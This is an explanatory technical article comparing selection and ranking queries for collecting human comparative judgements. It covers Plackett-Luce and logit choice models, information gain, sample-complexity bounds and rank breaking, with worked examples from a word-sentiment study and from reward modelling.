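# Picking the best item or ranking them all: how to ask human annotators for comparative judgements

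## What the two questions ask and how the answers are modelled

In comparative judgement, people give their opinions by comparing items with one another instead of marking each one on its own. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s to study perception, economists use it to study what people buy and how they travel, and AI developers use it to train models on human preferences. The person who supplies the judgements, called the annotator, sees a small set of items and answers a question about them. In a *selection query* they pick the single best (or worst) item, and in a *ranking query* they put the whole set in order. A ranking carries more information than a pick, but it takes longer to give and may be less reliable towards the bottom.

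A query here is one question about one set of items. K is the size of that set, and n is the number of items in the whole collection.

### Four questions about the same words

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, studied how a program can learn to tell positive words from negative ones by asking people about small sets of words. Their material included "happy", "safe", "worried" and "terrified". An annotator could face any of these questions about them:

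| Query | Question | Likely answer | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Is "worried" positive or negative? | negative | 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which is more positive, "safe" or "worried"? | safe | 2 |
| Selection, K = 4 | Which of the four is the most positive? | happy | 4 |
| Ranking, K = 4 | Put the four in order, most positive first | happy, safe, worried, terrified | 24 |

With two items, picking and ranking are the same task. With three or more, a ranking gives more information. When an annotator picks "happy" from four words, we learn that it beats each of the other three, but not how those three compare with each other. A ranking of the four words determines the order of all six pairs. For K items, a pick determines the order of K − 1 pairs and a ranking determines all K(K − 1)/2. Intermediate designs include the top-m query (the m best items in order) and the best-worst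 query (the best and the worst).

Comparing words, however many, does not show whether any of them is positive. In one of the study's selection screens, the correct pick for "most positive" was "bad" because the other words were worse. The researchers therefore asked annotators to label each pick as positive or negative, and in the ranking task to place a bar between the positive and negative words. This raises the number of possible answers at K = 4 to 8 for selection and 120 for ranking. All figures from this study refer to these enlarged queries.

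### What the learner wants to know

The value of an answer depends on what the learner, the program that fits a model to the answers, is meant to find. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, look for only the best item, and accept any item that would beat the true best one in a head-to-head comparison with probability above 1/2 − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. The order of the bottom half hardly matters for this goal. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, want a score for every item, so an error about a poor item counts as much as an error about a good one.

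The goal in the word study is a classifier, which has to place a boundary between negative and positive words. Comparisons help find the direction in which words become more positive, and the labels fix the point along that direction where negative turns into positive.

A reward model is a function that scores any response to any prompt. Developers fit it to human comparisons and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the scores have to carry over to responses and prompts the annotators never saw, and to people who took no part. These annotators typically compare two responses at a time. When they rank a longer list, developers often convert the ranking into pairs before fitting the model, which statisticians call *rank breaking*.

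### From scores to picks

Most work on these goals starts from one picture of how people answer. Item i has a true score $s_i$. The annotator perceives that score with a random error and picks the item that looks best at that moment:

$$U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{pick the item with the largest } U_i .$$

This is a *random utility model*. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces it to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927 and notes that the error can represent either one person's impression varying from one occasion to the next or differences among many people with fixed tastes who each answer once. The two interpretations are formally equivalent, so we cannot tell from the fitted scores alone whether an annotator was inconsistent or the annotators disagreed with each other.

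Both readings assume there is a score to perceive. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) challenges this assumption with a test from psychology, in which the researchers secretly swap an annotator's recorded preference and see whether the annotator notices. They argue that people may partly construct a preference while answering, in which case the wording and layout of a query could change the scores as well as the errors.

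The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the errors. With normally distributed errors and more than two items there is no simple formula. With independent errors from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $e^{-e^{-c}}$, the annotator picks item i from a set S with probability

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}, \qquad w_i = e^{s_i}.$$

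This is the *logit choice rule*, and $w_i$ is the weight of item i. For two items it reduces to $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$, the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models are based on. The probabilities depend only on the ratios of the weights, so comparisons can determine the scores only up to a constant.

If items A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, an annotator who sees all three picks A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7.

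Convenience is a major reason for choosing the Gumbel curve. McFadden, who calls it "Weibull", shows that if the errors are independent and share one distribution, only this curve leads to the logit rule. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested how realistic the curve is by comparing it with the scatter of real human scores around their model's predictions. The largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions was 9.5 percentage points for words and 3 for photographs, with the worst misfit in the extreme tails. The curve is therefore a usable approximation for photographs and a rougher one for words.

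### A ranking as a series of picks

To extend the rule to rankings, imagine that the annotator picks the best item, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and goes on until one item remains. The last place needs no decision, so a ranking of K items takes K − 1 picks. If each pick follows the logit rule, with the same weights throughout and no influence from earlier picks, the probability of the order $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K$ is

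$$P(r_1, \dots, r_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{w_{r_j}}{w_{r_j} + w_{r_{j+1}} + \dots + w_{r_K}} .$$

This is the *Plackett-Luce model*. In the example, the annotator puts A first with probability 4/7 and then prefers B to C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The other orders follow in the same way:

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 (38.1%) |
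| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 (19.0%) |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 (22.9%) |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 (5.7%) |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 1/21 (4.8%) |

The probabilities of the two orders with A on top add up to 12/21, or 4/7, which is the probability that A wins a selection query. Under the model, a ranking therefore contains the answer to the selection query and K − 2 further picks. A is above B in three of the orders, with total probability 14/21, or 2/3, which is also the probability that A wins a direct comparison with B, given their weights of 4 and 2.

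Hajek and colleagues describe the same model as a race. Each item's finishing time is drawn from an exponential distribution, with a shorter average for better items, and the order of finish is the ranking. Exponential times are memoryless, so when the first item finishes, the remaining times of the others have the same distributions as at the start. Sorting the items once by their perceived scores therefore gives the same probabilities as picking them one after another with new errors each time. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, note that the two procedures generally give different probabilities for other error distributions.

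The formula also depends on whether the annotator builds the ranking from the top or from the bottom, by removing the worst item first. In the table, C comes last with probability 64/105, about 61%. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues model picking the worst item as a logit choice with the scores reversed, which gives C a probability of 4/7, about 57%, of being picked. The gap is small here, but a learner that mixes "pick the best" and "pick the worst" queries in effect uses two slightly inconsistent models.

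The claim that a ranking contains the pick is thus a result about the model, and it holds for people only if they choose a first place in a ranking as they would choose a single favourite. Ragain and Ugander fitted Plackett-Luce and two more flexible models to sushi preferences, ranked-choice elections, car races and search results. The flexible models predicted first places about as well as Plackett-Luce and later places much better. Plackett-Luce is therefore least trustworthy for the later places, which are what a ranking adds to a pick, though this does not prove that people become careless as they move down a list. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) points to another limit, which is that Plackett-Luce spreads its probability around a single order, whereas two groups of annotators with opposite tastes would produce two peaks.

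### When the other items on the list matter

Under the logit rule, the odds of picking item $i$ over item $j$ are $w_i/w_j$, whatever else is in the set. If A is twice as likely to be picked as B when C is on the list, it is still twice as likely when C is removed. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule from it in 1959.

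McFadden's survey gives an example where the logit rule fails. People choose between a bicycle and a pony, and half choose each. Then a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in colour and trim. People who preferred the pony still do, so the pony should keep its half and each bicycle should get a quarter. With equal weights, the logit rule instead predicts a third for each option.

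Near-duplicates like the second bicycle are common in text, since a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested how they affect a reward model. They took one factual question and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. A simulated annotator, itself GPT-4, preferred the fuller kind about 70% of the time. When each training query held one answer of each kind, the reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each query held one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%, because the three similar answers split 70% of the picks, about 23% each, while the short answer got 30% and therefore the highest weight.

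The experiment used a single question and a deliberately lopsided set of answers, but the mechanism does not depend on the question or on the annotator being simulated. Asking annotators to pick the best answer splits the vote between near-duplicates, which a ranking can avoid. If everyone who likes fuller answers ranks all three of them at the top, each is above the short answer in 70% of the rankings, and rank breaking recovers the majority's preference.

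Duplicates can still shift the result when annotators compare pairs. Halpern and colleagues explain that when the Bradley-Terry model does not hold exactly, the fitted reward orders responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival, and duplicates change the pool of rivals. Replacing people with language models does not solve the problem either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models against six axioms of rational choice, and they satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives least well.

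### Queries, seconds and quality

Which question is better depends on how many queries the learner needs, how long each takes, and how good the answers are. The *sample complexity* is the number of answered queries needed to reach a stated accuracy. Saha and Gopalan count each query once, however many items it shows, while Hajek and colleagues state their results in items shown, so one ranking of ten items counts the same as five pairs.

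Fewer queries do not always mean less work. To reach 75% accuracy on the word task, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues needed 1,310 labels, 468 selections from four words or 191 rankings of four words. In their timing experiment, a label took 4.37 seconds on average, a selection 6.5 seconds and a ranking 17.3 seconds. At those speeds, labelling would take about 95 minutes, selecting 51 minutes and ranking 55 minutes. Ranking needed three fifths fewer queries than selection but still took slightly longer, because each ranking took 2.7 times as long as a selection and replaced only about 2.5 selections.

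Time per answer depends on the material as much as on the question. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them one by one, since a comparison roughly doubles the reading. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found a large difference on a more demanding task, where a comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and filling in an expert's scoring rubric took 4.73. The comparisons also recovered the known differences in quality more accurately than the rubric scores did.

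Quality here means how often answers agree with the truth or, where there is no agreed truth, with other annotators or with the same annotator on another day. The random-utility model represents poor quality as larger errors, which bring the weights closer together. Doubling the size of the errors turns the weights 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 1.4 and 1, and the chance that the annotator picks A drops from 57% to 45%. The learner then gets less information from each answer, so it needs more queries. The counts of 468 and 191 came from simulated annotators whose perceived scores were equally noisy in both tasks. If people rank less carefully than they pick, the learner needs more than 191 rankings, and selection is faster by more than four minutes.

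## How much one answer can tell the learner

The number of queries a learner needs depends on how much information it gets from each answer, which information theory measures in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. More generally, an answer to a question with $N$ equally likely answers carries $\log_2 N$ bits.

### The ceilings

A selection query has K possible answers, so a pick carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. A ranking query has K! possible answers (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. With four items, the limits are 2 bits and 4.6 bits. The gap widens as the set grows, because doubling the set raises the limit for a pick by only one bit, while adding the Kth item alone raises the limit for a ranking by $\log_2 K$ bits, since that item can go in any of K places.

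The labels in the word study raise these limits. Labelling the pick as positive or negative doubles the number of possible answers to 2K. In a ranking, the bar between positive and negative words can go in K + 1 places, which gives K! × (K + 1) = (K + 1)! possible answers.

| K | Selection | Selection with label | Ranking | Ranking with bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2.6 bits |
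| 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 21.8 | 25.3 |

At K = 4, the bar labels all four words but adds only 2.3 bits, whereas four unrelated labels could add 4 bits. Once the words are in order, a positive word cannot rank below a negative one, which rules out most combinations of labels.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use the same counts, but their table gives about 4.3 bits for a ranking of four words with a bar, while their formula gives $\log_2 120$, or 6.9 bits. The printed number looks like a mistake, since it is lower than the maximum for the order alone. It does not affect which words they choose to show, because that choice depends on the probabilities of the answers.

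### Why the gain is smaller than the ceiling

An answer reaches its ceiling only if every possible answer was equally likely beforehand and the annotator makes no errors. To handle other cases we need *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The *information gain* of a query is the expected fall in the learner's entropy after one answer, a definition that *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) takes from the theory of experimental design, citing a paper by Lindley from 1956. If θ stands for the unknown scores and y for the answer, the gain can be written in two ways:

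$$I = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\,H(\theta \mid y) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,H(y \mid \theta).$$

The second form is more useful here, and *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) bases its method for choosing questions on it. The information gain is the entropy of the answer under the learner's predictions, minus the entropy that would remain given the true scores. That remaining entropy comes from the annotator's errors.

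This form also takes less computation, because it needs only the probabilities of the answers. The first form requires a separate belief update for every possible answer, which means 24 updates for a ranking of four items.

### A worked example with three items

Suppose the learner knows that three items X, Y and Z have the weights 4, 2 and 1 but not which item has which weight. All six assignments are equally likely.

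In a selection query, the learner assigns each of the three items a probability of 1/3, so the entropy of the answer is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. If the learner knew the weights, the probabilities would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the entropy would still be 1.379 bits. The gain is the difference, about 0.21 bits.

We can check this by calculating how much the learner's uncertainty falls. Before the query, the learner's uncertainty about the six assignments is $\log_2 6 = 2.585$ bits. If the annotator picks X, then X has weight 4 with probability 4/7, weight 2 with probability 2/7 and weight 1 with probability 1/7, and the order of Y and Z is as uncertain as before. The remaining entropy is 1.379 bits for the weight of X plus 1 bit for the order of Y and Z, or 2.379 bits in total, so the uncertainty again falls by 0.21 bits.

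A ranking of three items has six possible orders, equally likely in advance, so the entropy of the answer is 2.585 bits. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of picks. Under this model, the noise in the first pick is 1.379 bits, as before, and the second pick adds 0.862 bits on average, for a total of 2.241 bits. The learner therefore gains 2.585 − 2.241, or about 0.34 bits.

The next table repeats the calculation for annotators who make larger or smaller errors. The same three items have weights of 100, 10 and 1 when the errors are 3.3 times smaller, and 2, 1.4 and 1 when the errors are twice as large.

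| Query | 2, 1.4, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 100, 10, 1 | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.04 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.68 bits | 1 bit |
| Selection | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| Ranking | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.67 | 2.58 |

Noise affects the information gain much more than the type of question does. Doubling the errors cuts the gain to a little over a quarter of its previous value, while switching from picking to ranking raises it by 55 to 75 per cent. A careful pick, with weights of 100, 10 and 1, yields 1.08 bits, three times as much as a careless ranking with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

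The loss does not depend on the logit rule. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, studied an annotator who gives the true answer with probability α and otherwise picks at random. For four items and α = 0.7, their formula gives at most 0.87 bits per answer, out of a possible 2. If the learner could identify and discard the random answers, it would keep 70% of the 2 bits, or 1.4. It therefore loses 0.6 bits because some answers are random, and about another 0.5 because it cannot tell which ones.

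### Why counting pairs is misleading

Ranking three items gives the learner less information than three separate pairwise comparisons, and picking the best of the three gives less than two. With the weights 4, 2 and 1, the ranking yields 0.34 bits, while three separate pairwise questions would yield 0.42 bits in total. The pick yields 0.21 bits, while two separate questions, X against Y and X against Z, would yield 0.29 bits.

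The pairs taken from a single answer share their errors. If the annotator overrates X while answering, X beats both Y and Z, and the learner gets two wrong results from one misjudgement. With separate questions, the errors can cancel out.

The mismatch grows with the size of the set. A bound that Hajek and colleagues derived on the error of estimated scores implies that, when the items are nearly equal, a ranking of K items is worth

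$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

separate pairwise comparisons. Applying the same calculation to the first pick alone gives $2(1 - 1/K)$ for a selection.

| K | Pairs in a selection | Worth | Pairs in a ranking | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.75 | 28 | 10.6 |

A pick among nearly equal items gives the learner less information than two comparisons, however many items the annotator looks at. Counting pairs overstates the information in both picks and rankings, but it overstates picks more, so it understates the advantage of ranking. At K = 8, a ranking contains four times as many pairs as a pick but gives six times as much information. All of this assumes that people rank as carefully as they pick.

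Ranking has a smaller advantage over picking if the goal is only to find the best item. In the example with weights 4, 2 and 1, a pick yields 0.17 bits about which item is best and a ranking yields 0.26, so the ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.5. The lower places still help because an item in second place is more likely to be the true best than one in third. If the annotator made no errors, the lower places would add nothing, because the pick would already identify the best item.

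### Larger sets

Adding items to a query raises the information gain, but Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found diminishing returns for both types of question, especially when annotators' errors were large relative to the differences between items. They describe this noise with the ratio a/σ, where a is how fast a word's perceived score rises as the word moves away from the boundary between negative and positive, and σ is the size of the errors. When a/σ is small, annotators have trouble distinguishing even words that are far apart.

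For selection, noise makes the returns from adding items diminish faster. Without errors, going from four items to eight raises the gain from 2 bits to 3, an increase of 50%. When the items are nearly equal, a pick from eight is worth 1.75 comparisons instead of 1.5, an increase of only 17%, although the annotator reads twice as many items.

This explanation does not apply to rankings. By the formula above, each item added to a ranking of nearly equal items adds between one and two comparisons, and the amount rises slightly with K. The diminishing returns that the researchers found for rankings may come from how their program builds a set, since it adds the most informative words first and less useful ones later. They also found that the ratios between the gains from different queries stayed about the same throughout learning, so the advantage of a ranking lasted beyond the early stages.

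Pallone and colleagues prove that once a selection query has more than two items, an extra item sometimes adds no information. For example, if the annotator picks X or Y at random whenever Z is the true favourite, those answers look like a mixture of the answers given when X or Y is the favourite. The learner therefore cannot recognise the cases where Z is best, and would learn more from a query without Z.

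### Which items to show

A query can be uninformative for two reasons, which correspond to the two terms of the information gain. If the learner can already predict the answer, the first term is close to zero. For example, a learner with a rough idea of the scale gains little from asking whether "happy" or "terrified" is more positive. If the annotator cannot tell the items apart, the second term is about as large as the first and they cancel. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give the example of the neutral word "table". People disagree about whether it is positive, but mostly because of noise, so more answers would not teach the learner much. Ranking such words instead of picking one does not help, because it only adds more random choices.

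A good set has an order that the learner cannot predict but the annotator can see clearly. Some robots learn a person's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. A popular method chooses the question expected to rule out the most candidate preferences, but ignores whether the person can tell the movements apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score on this measure, because the answer is completely unpredictable. Less extremely, the method might ask whether the robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain, by contrast, gives identical options a value of zero.

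They then compared the two methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, without knowing which method had chosen them. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

Which items are best to show also depends on whether the annotator will pick or rank. Under the random-answer noise that Pallone and colleagues studied, the best set for a selection query is one where the learner considers every item equally likely to be the favourite. If the learner is already sure that X is far better than Y and Z but does not know how Y and Z compare, it learns almost nothing from a pick, because the answer will be X, while a ranking also compares Y with Z. If X is instead far worse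 than the other two, the pick already compares Y with Z, so a full ranking adds work but hardly any information.

Several studies found that choosing the items well makes a large difference. In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019) had simulated annotators rank two to four items by their similarity to a reference item. When the program chose the items by information gain, larger sets gave better results, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons in each ranking. With random items, this benefit disappeared. In simulations by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, picking from two well-chosen words reduced the error faster than ranking two random words.

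Choosing informative questions also helps when information is not measured in bits. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, tried three other measures, one of which scores a question by how much it improves the learner's certainty about its least certain pair. In their simulations, all three did about equally well and clearly better than choosing questions at random.

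Finding the best set is hard because there are so many to choose from. The 5,000 words in the word study form about 26 trillion sets of four. The program builds each set one word at a time, adding whichever word most increases the estimated gain. It estimates the gain by sampling classifiers that fit the answers so far and looking for words on which each classifier makes a confident prediction but the predictions disagree. Building a set of four this way takes about 20,000 evaluations, but it does not guarantee the best possible set.

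## How many answers are needed for different learning goals

Information gain describes a single answer. The number of answers a learner needs also depends on its goal, and theorists have separately studied finding a good item, ordering the whole collection, scoring every item and learning a classifier. Most of their results give only the *order* of the number, meaning how it grows with the size of the collection and the accuracy required. The order omits constant factors, so a method that needs 3n queries and one that needs 50n are both of order n.

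### Finding a near-best item

Saha and Gopalan study a learner that looks for the best of n items when answers follow the Plackett-Luce model. The learner may choose each set of items after seeing the earlier answers. The tolerance ε limits how far the chosen item may fall short of the best one, and δ is the risk of failure we accept. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner has to return an item with more than two thirds of the best item's weight at least 95% of the time.

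They proved that in the hardest cases a learner that uses selection queries needs a number of queries of order

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Doubling the size of the collection doubles the number of answers needed, halving ε quadruples it, and lowering δ from 5% to 0.5% raises it by about three quarters. The set size K does not appear in the formula, so picking from twenty items at a time saves at most a constant factor over comparing pairs.

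The hardest cases are collections of nearly equal items. Suppose the learner wants to know whether X is better than Y. In a set of K near-equal items, only about 2 in K picks will be X or Y, and the rest give no information about this pair. By Saha and Gopalan's bound, the learner needs about 150 picks of X or Y to keep the chance of overestimating X's win rate by 0.1 below 5%. That takes 150 pairwise queries or about 750 selections from sets of ten. But each selection from ten also tests the other eight items, so the total number of answers needed to compare all the items is about the same with either method.

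One of their algorithms splits the collection into n/K groups, shows each group about $(K/2\varepsilon^2)\ln(K/\delta)$ times, keeps the item with the most wins in each group, and repeats with the survivors. Multiplying the number of groups by the number of showings per group cancels K everywhere except inside the logarithm. Another algorithm removes the logarithm of K too, but it must be allowed to use smaller sets as well.

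The proof that no algorithm can do better starts from a collection in which one item is slightly better than the rest, which are all equal. Each of the other n − 1 items is the best in some alternative collection, and the algorithm has to rule out all of these alternatives. One pick from K nearly equal items gives evidence of order ε²/K about each item, which adds up to order ε² for the whole set, whatever its size. This fits the earlier finding that a pick among nearly equal items is worth less than two pairwise comparisons.

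Rankings do reduce the number of answers needed. If annotators give the m best items in order, the lower bound falls by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan's algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of it. A full ranking of K items therefore reduces the number by a factor on the order of K. For small sets this overstates the saving, because the last place involves no choice and the later picks are made from fewer items. By the comparison values in the previous section, a ranking of nearly equal items is worth 2.6 picks of the best item at K = 4 and 7.9 at K = 10.

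The result for selections changes when one item clearly stands out. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019), the number of selections needed to find the exact best item grows, apart from logarithms, as

$$\frac{W_K}{K}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where the best item has weight 1, $\Delta_i$ is the gap between its weight and that of item i, and $W_K$ is the sum of the K largest weights. If all the other items have weight 0.99, the factor $W_K/K$ is 0.99 for sets of ten, so large sets bring no benefit. If the others have weight 0.01, it is 0.11. The favourite then wins nearly every time, and each answer counts against nine rivals at once.

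### Ordering the whole collection

*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) showed that when a learner has to put all n items in order, selection queries again don't reduce the number of answers needed compared with pairs. The learner needs on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\ln(n/\delta)$ answers for any K, and top-m answers again reduce this number by a factor of m.

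The method first finds a good reference item. It divides the other items into groups of K − 1, adds the reference item to each group, and collects many picks of the winner from each group. It uses these picks to estimate how often each item beats the reference item, then sorts the collection by that estimate. Items from different groups never appear together, but all are scored against the same reference item.

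This formula differs from the one for a single near-best item only in having n inside the logarithm, because the learner has to be right about all the items at the same time. With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, this makes the number of answers about 3.3 times as large. The tolerance also has a different meaning here: the learner may swap two items if their weights differ by less than ε, on a scale where the best item has weight 1. The resulting order can therefore be quite wrong near the bottom. With ε = 0.1, items of weight 0.05 and 0.01 may come in either order, even though people would prefer the first one 83% of the time.

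### Estimating every item's score

Hajek and colleagues assume that the learner fixes the sets in advance and that each annotator independently ranks one set. To make the average error small, the number of rankings multiplied by the number of items in each must grow at least in proportion to n.

The proof uses an imaginary learner that sees the annotators' perceived scores directly, which is more information than a real learner gets. Even this learner gets only one noisy reading each time an item appears. If each item appears r times, the average squared error is at least about 1/(2r). With 50 appearances per item, a typical score is off by about 0.1, or about 10% in the weight. The argument holds for any random-utility model with independent errors, however the question is worded.

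They also proved that showing annotators on the order of n log n items in total is enough if the learner assigns the items at random. Random assignment leaves some items with few appearances or few links to the rest, and the extra factor of log n makes up for this. The links matter because if no annotator ever compares an item from one half of the collection with an item from the other, we can't learn how the two halves relate, however much data we collect.

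These formulas depend only on the total number of items shown, so a few long rankings are about as good as many short ones, though the constant factors favour longer rankings. The next table uses the study's more precise error bound for nearly equal items to calculate how many ranking or selection queries match 1,000 pairwise comparisons.

| K | Rankings | Items shown | Selections | Items shown |
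|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 261 | 1,043 | 667 | 2,667 |
| 8 | 95 | 757 | 571 | 4,571 |
| 16 | 40 | 634 | 533 | 8,533 |
| 32 | 18 | 573 | 516 | 16,516 |

As the sets grow, the total number of items falls with rankings but rises steeply with selections. With rankings, the total cannot fall below 500, and most of the reduction happens by K = 8.

The researchers checked the first pattern by simulating rankings of 1,024 items and cutting them into shorter pieces. For the same number of items shown, pairs had about four times the squared error of the uncut rankings when all items were equally good, and about six times when the scores were spread out so that the best possible item would beat the worst 98% of the time. Unlike people, the simulated annotators were as careful with the 1,000th place as with the first.

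### Learning a classifier

The classifier in the word study is a direction in a space of d = 301 dimensions, since the program describes each word by 300 numbers and needs one more for the boundary. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues derived bounds on the expected number of queries, E[T], until the typical variance per dimension falls below a target v:

$$\frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{\log_2\frac{2M^2}{\pi e v}}{\log_2 N}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[T]\;\le\;\frac{d}{2L}\log_2\frac{e^4d^2M^2}{2\sqrt2\,(d+2)\,v}-1 .$$

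N is the number of possible answers, which is 2K for a selection with a label and (K + 1)! for a ranking with a bar. The learner initially knows only that each coordinate lies between −M and M. L is the least information, in bits, that any answer provides.

The lower bound on the number of answers is the information the learner needs divided by the most information one answer can carry. With M = 1 and v = 0.001, the learner needs about 1,185 bits, which takes at least 395 selections from four words or 172 rankings of four words.

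The lower bound predicts the ratios in the simulations surprisingly well. By the ceilings alone, the numbers of labels, selections and rankings should be in the proportion 6.9 to 2.3 to 1. The actual counts for 75% accuracy were in the proportion 6.9 to 2.5 to 1. Noise evidently reduced the three kinds of answer by similar proportions. For landscape photographs, reaching 65% accuracy took roughly 900 selections or 400 rankings, while labels did not get there within 2,000 queries. (The paper's text prints the 900 and the 400 in the opposite order, but its results show that ranking was fastest.)

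The upper bound is less certain because it depends on L. In the same example, it is about 3,400 queries if every answer provides at least one bit and about 34,000 if the minimum is a tenth of a bit. The researchers assume that the minimum stays above zero throughout learning because the words are diverse and people answer better than chance. They conclude that the learner's uncertainty falls exponentially with the number of queries.

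That conclusion cannot hold indefinitely under their noise model. As the learner gets closer to the right direction, the remaining questions concern smaller differences, but the annotators' errors stay the same size. Averaging noisy answers reduces the variance in proportion to 1/t after t answers, the same rate as in Hajek and colleagues' error bound. At that rate, the t-th answer provides about 0.72 d/t bits, where d is the number of dimensions. With 301 dimensions, this is 0.22 bits for the 1,000th answer and 0.02 bits for the 10,000th.

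The theorem still holds for a fixed target if L is the smallest gain before the learner stops. But L then shrinks roughly in proportion to v, so reducing the variance tenfold takes about ten times as many queries, whereas the exponential rule would add only a fixed number. That rule would apply to annotators who give the true answer with the same probability however close the items are, provided the learner never runs out of suitable items.

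Both bounds are lower for rankings than for selections, but the ranges overlap, so the theorem does not settle whether rankings need fewer queries, although Martín-Urcelay and colleagues take it as confirmation that they do. A better argument is that, in their model, a ranking already includes the pick. The stopping rule is also fairly weak because it uses the determinant of the covariance matrix. The determinant measures the volume of the remaining uncertainty, which can be small even when the learner knows very little about some directions.

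### Breaking answers into pairs

Many of these methods rely on rank breaking. If an annotator picks A from A, B and C, the learner records that A beat B and A beat C. This looks suspicious, because the annotator never compared A with B alone. Under the Plackett-Luce model it is valid, since the other items cancel out:

$$P(\text{A picked}\mid\text{A or B picked})=\frac{w_A/\sum_j w_j}{(w_A+w_B)/\sum_j w_j}=\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B}.$$

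When annotators pick either A or B, the share of those picks that go to A is therefore an unbiased estimate of how often A would beat B in a direct comparison. This holds even if the third item changes from query to query or the learner chooses it based on earlier answers.

Other kinds of answer, such as partial orders, can lead to biased estimates. Khetan and Oh explain that if a learner extracts every known pair from a partial order and weights all the pairs equally, the error may never reach zero, even with unlimited data (*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, 2016).

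For example, suppose annotators rank items A, B and C, with weights 4, 2 and 1, by the Plackett-Luce model, but report only which item came last. C is last in 64 out of 105 cases, B in 30 and A in 11. The learner records a win for A over B when B is last, a win for B over A when A is last, and nothing about the two when C is last. A therefore wins 30 of the 41 recorded comparisons with B, or 73%, when the true figure is 67%. The fitted weights approach 5.8, 2.1 and 1, and more answers reduce the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them. If annotators instead choose the worst item directly by a reversed logit rule, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues assume, the same pairs are valid.

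Khetan and Oh describe a rule for avoiding the bias, which builds on earlier work by Azari Soufiani and others. A *separator* is an item that divides all the others in the set into those known to be better and those known to be worse, with at least one in the worse group. The learner keeps only the comparisons between a separator and the items below it, and weights all comparisons from one separator equally. In their example of a partial order of six items, thirteen pairs are known but the learner keeps only six. In a selection the winner is a separator, and in a full ranking every item except the last is one, so the learner can use all the pairs from either.

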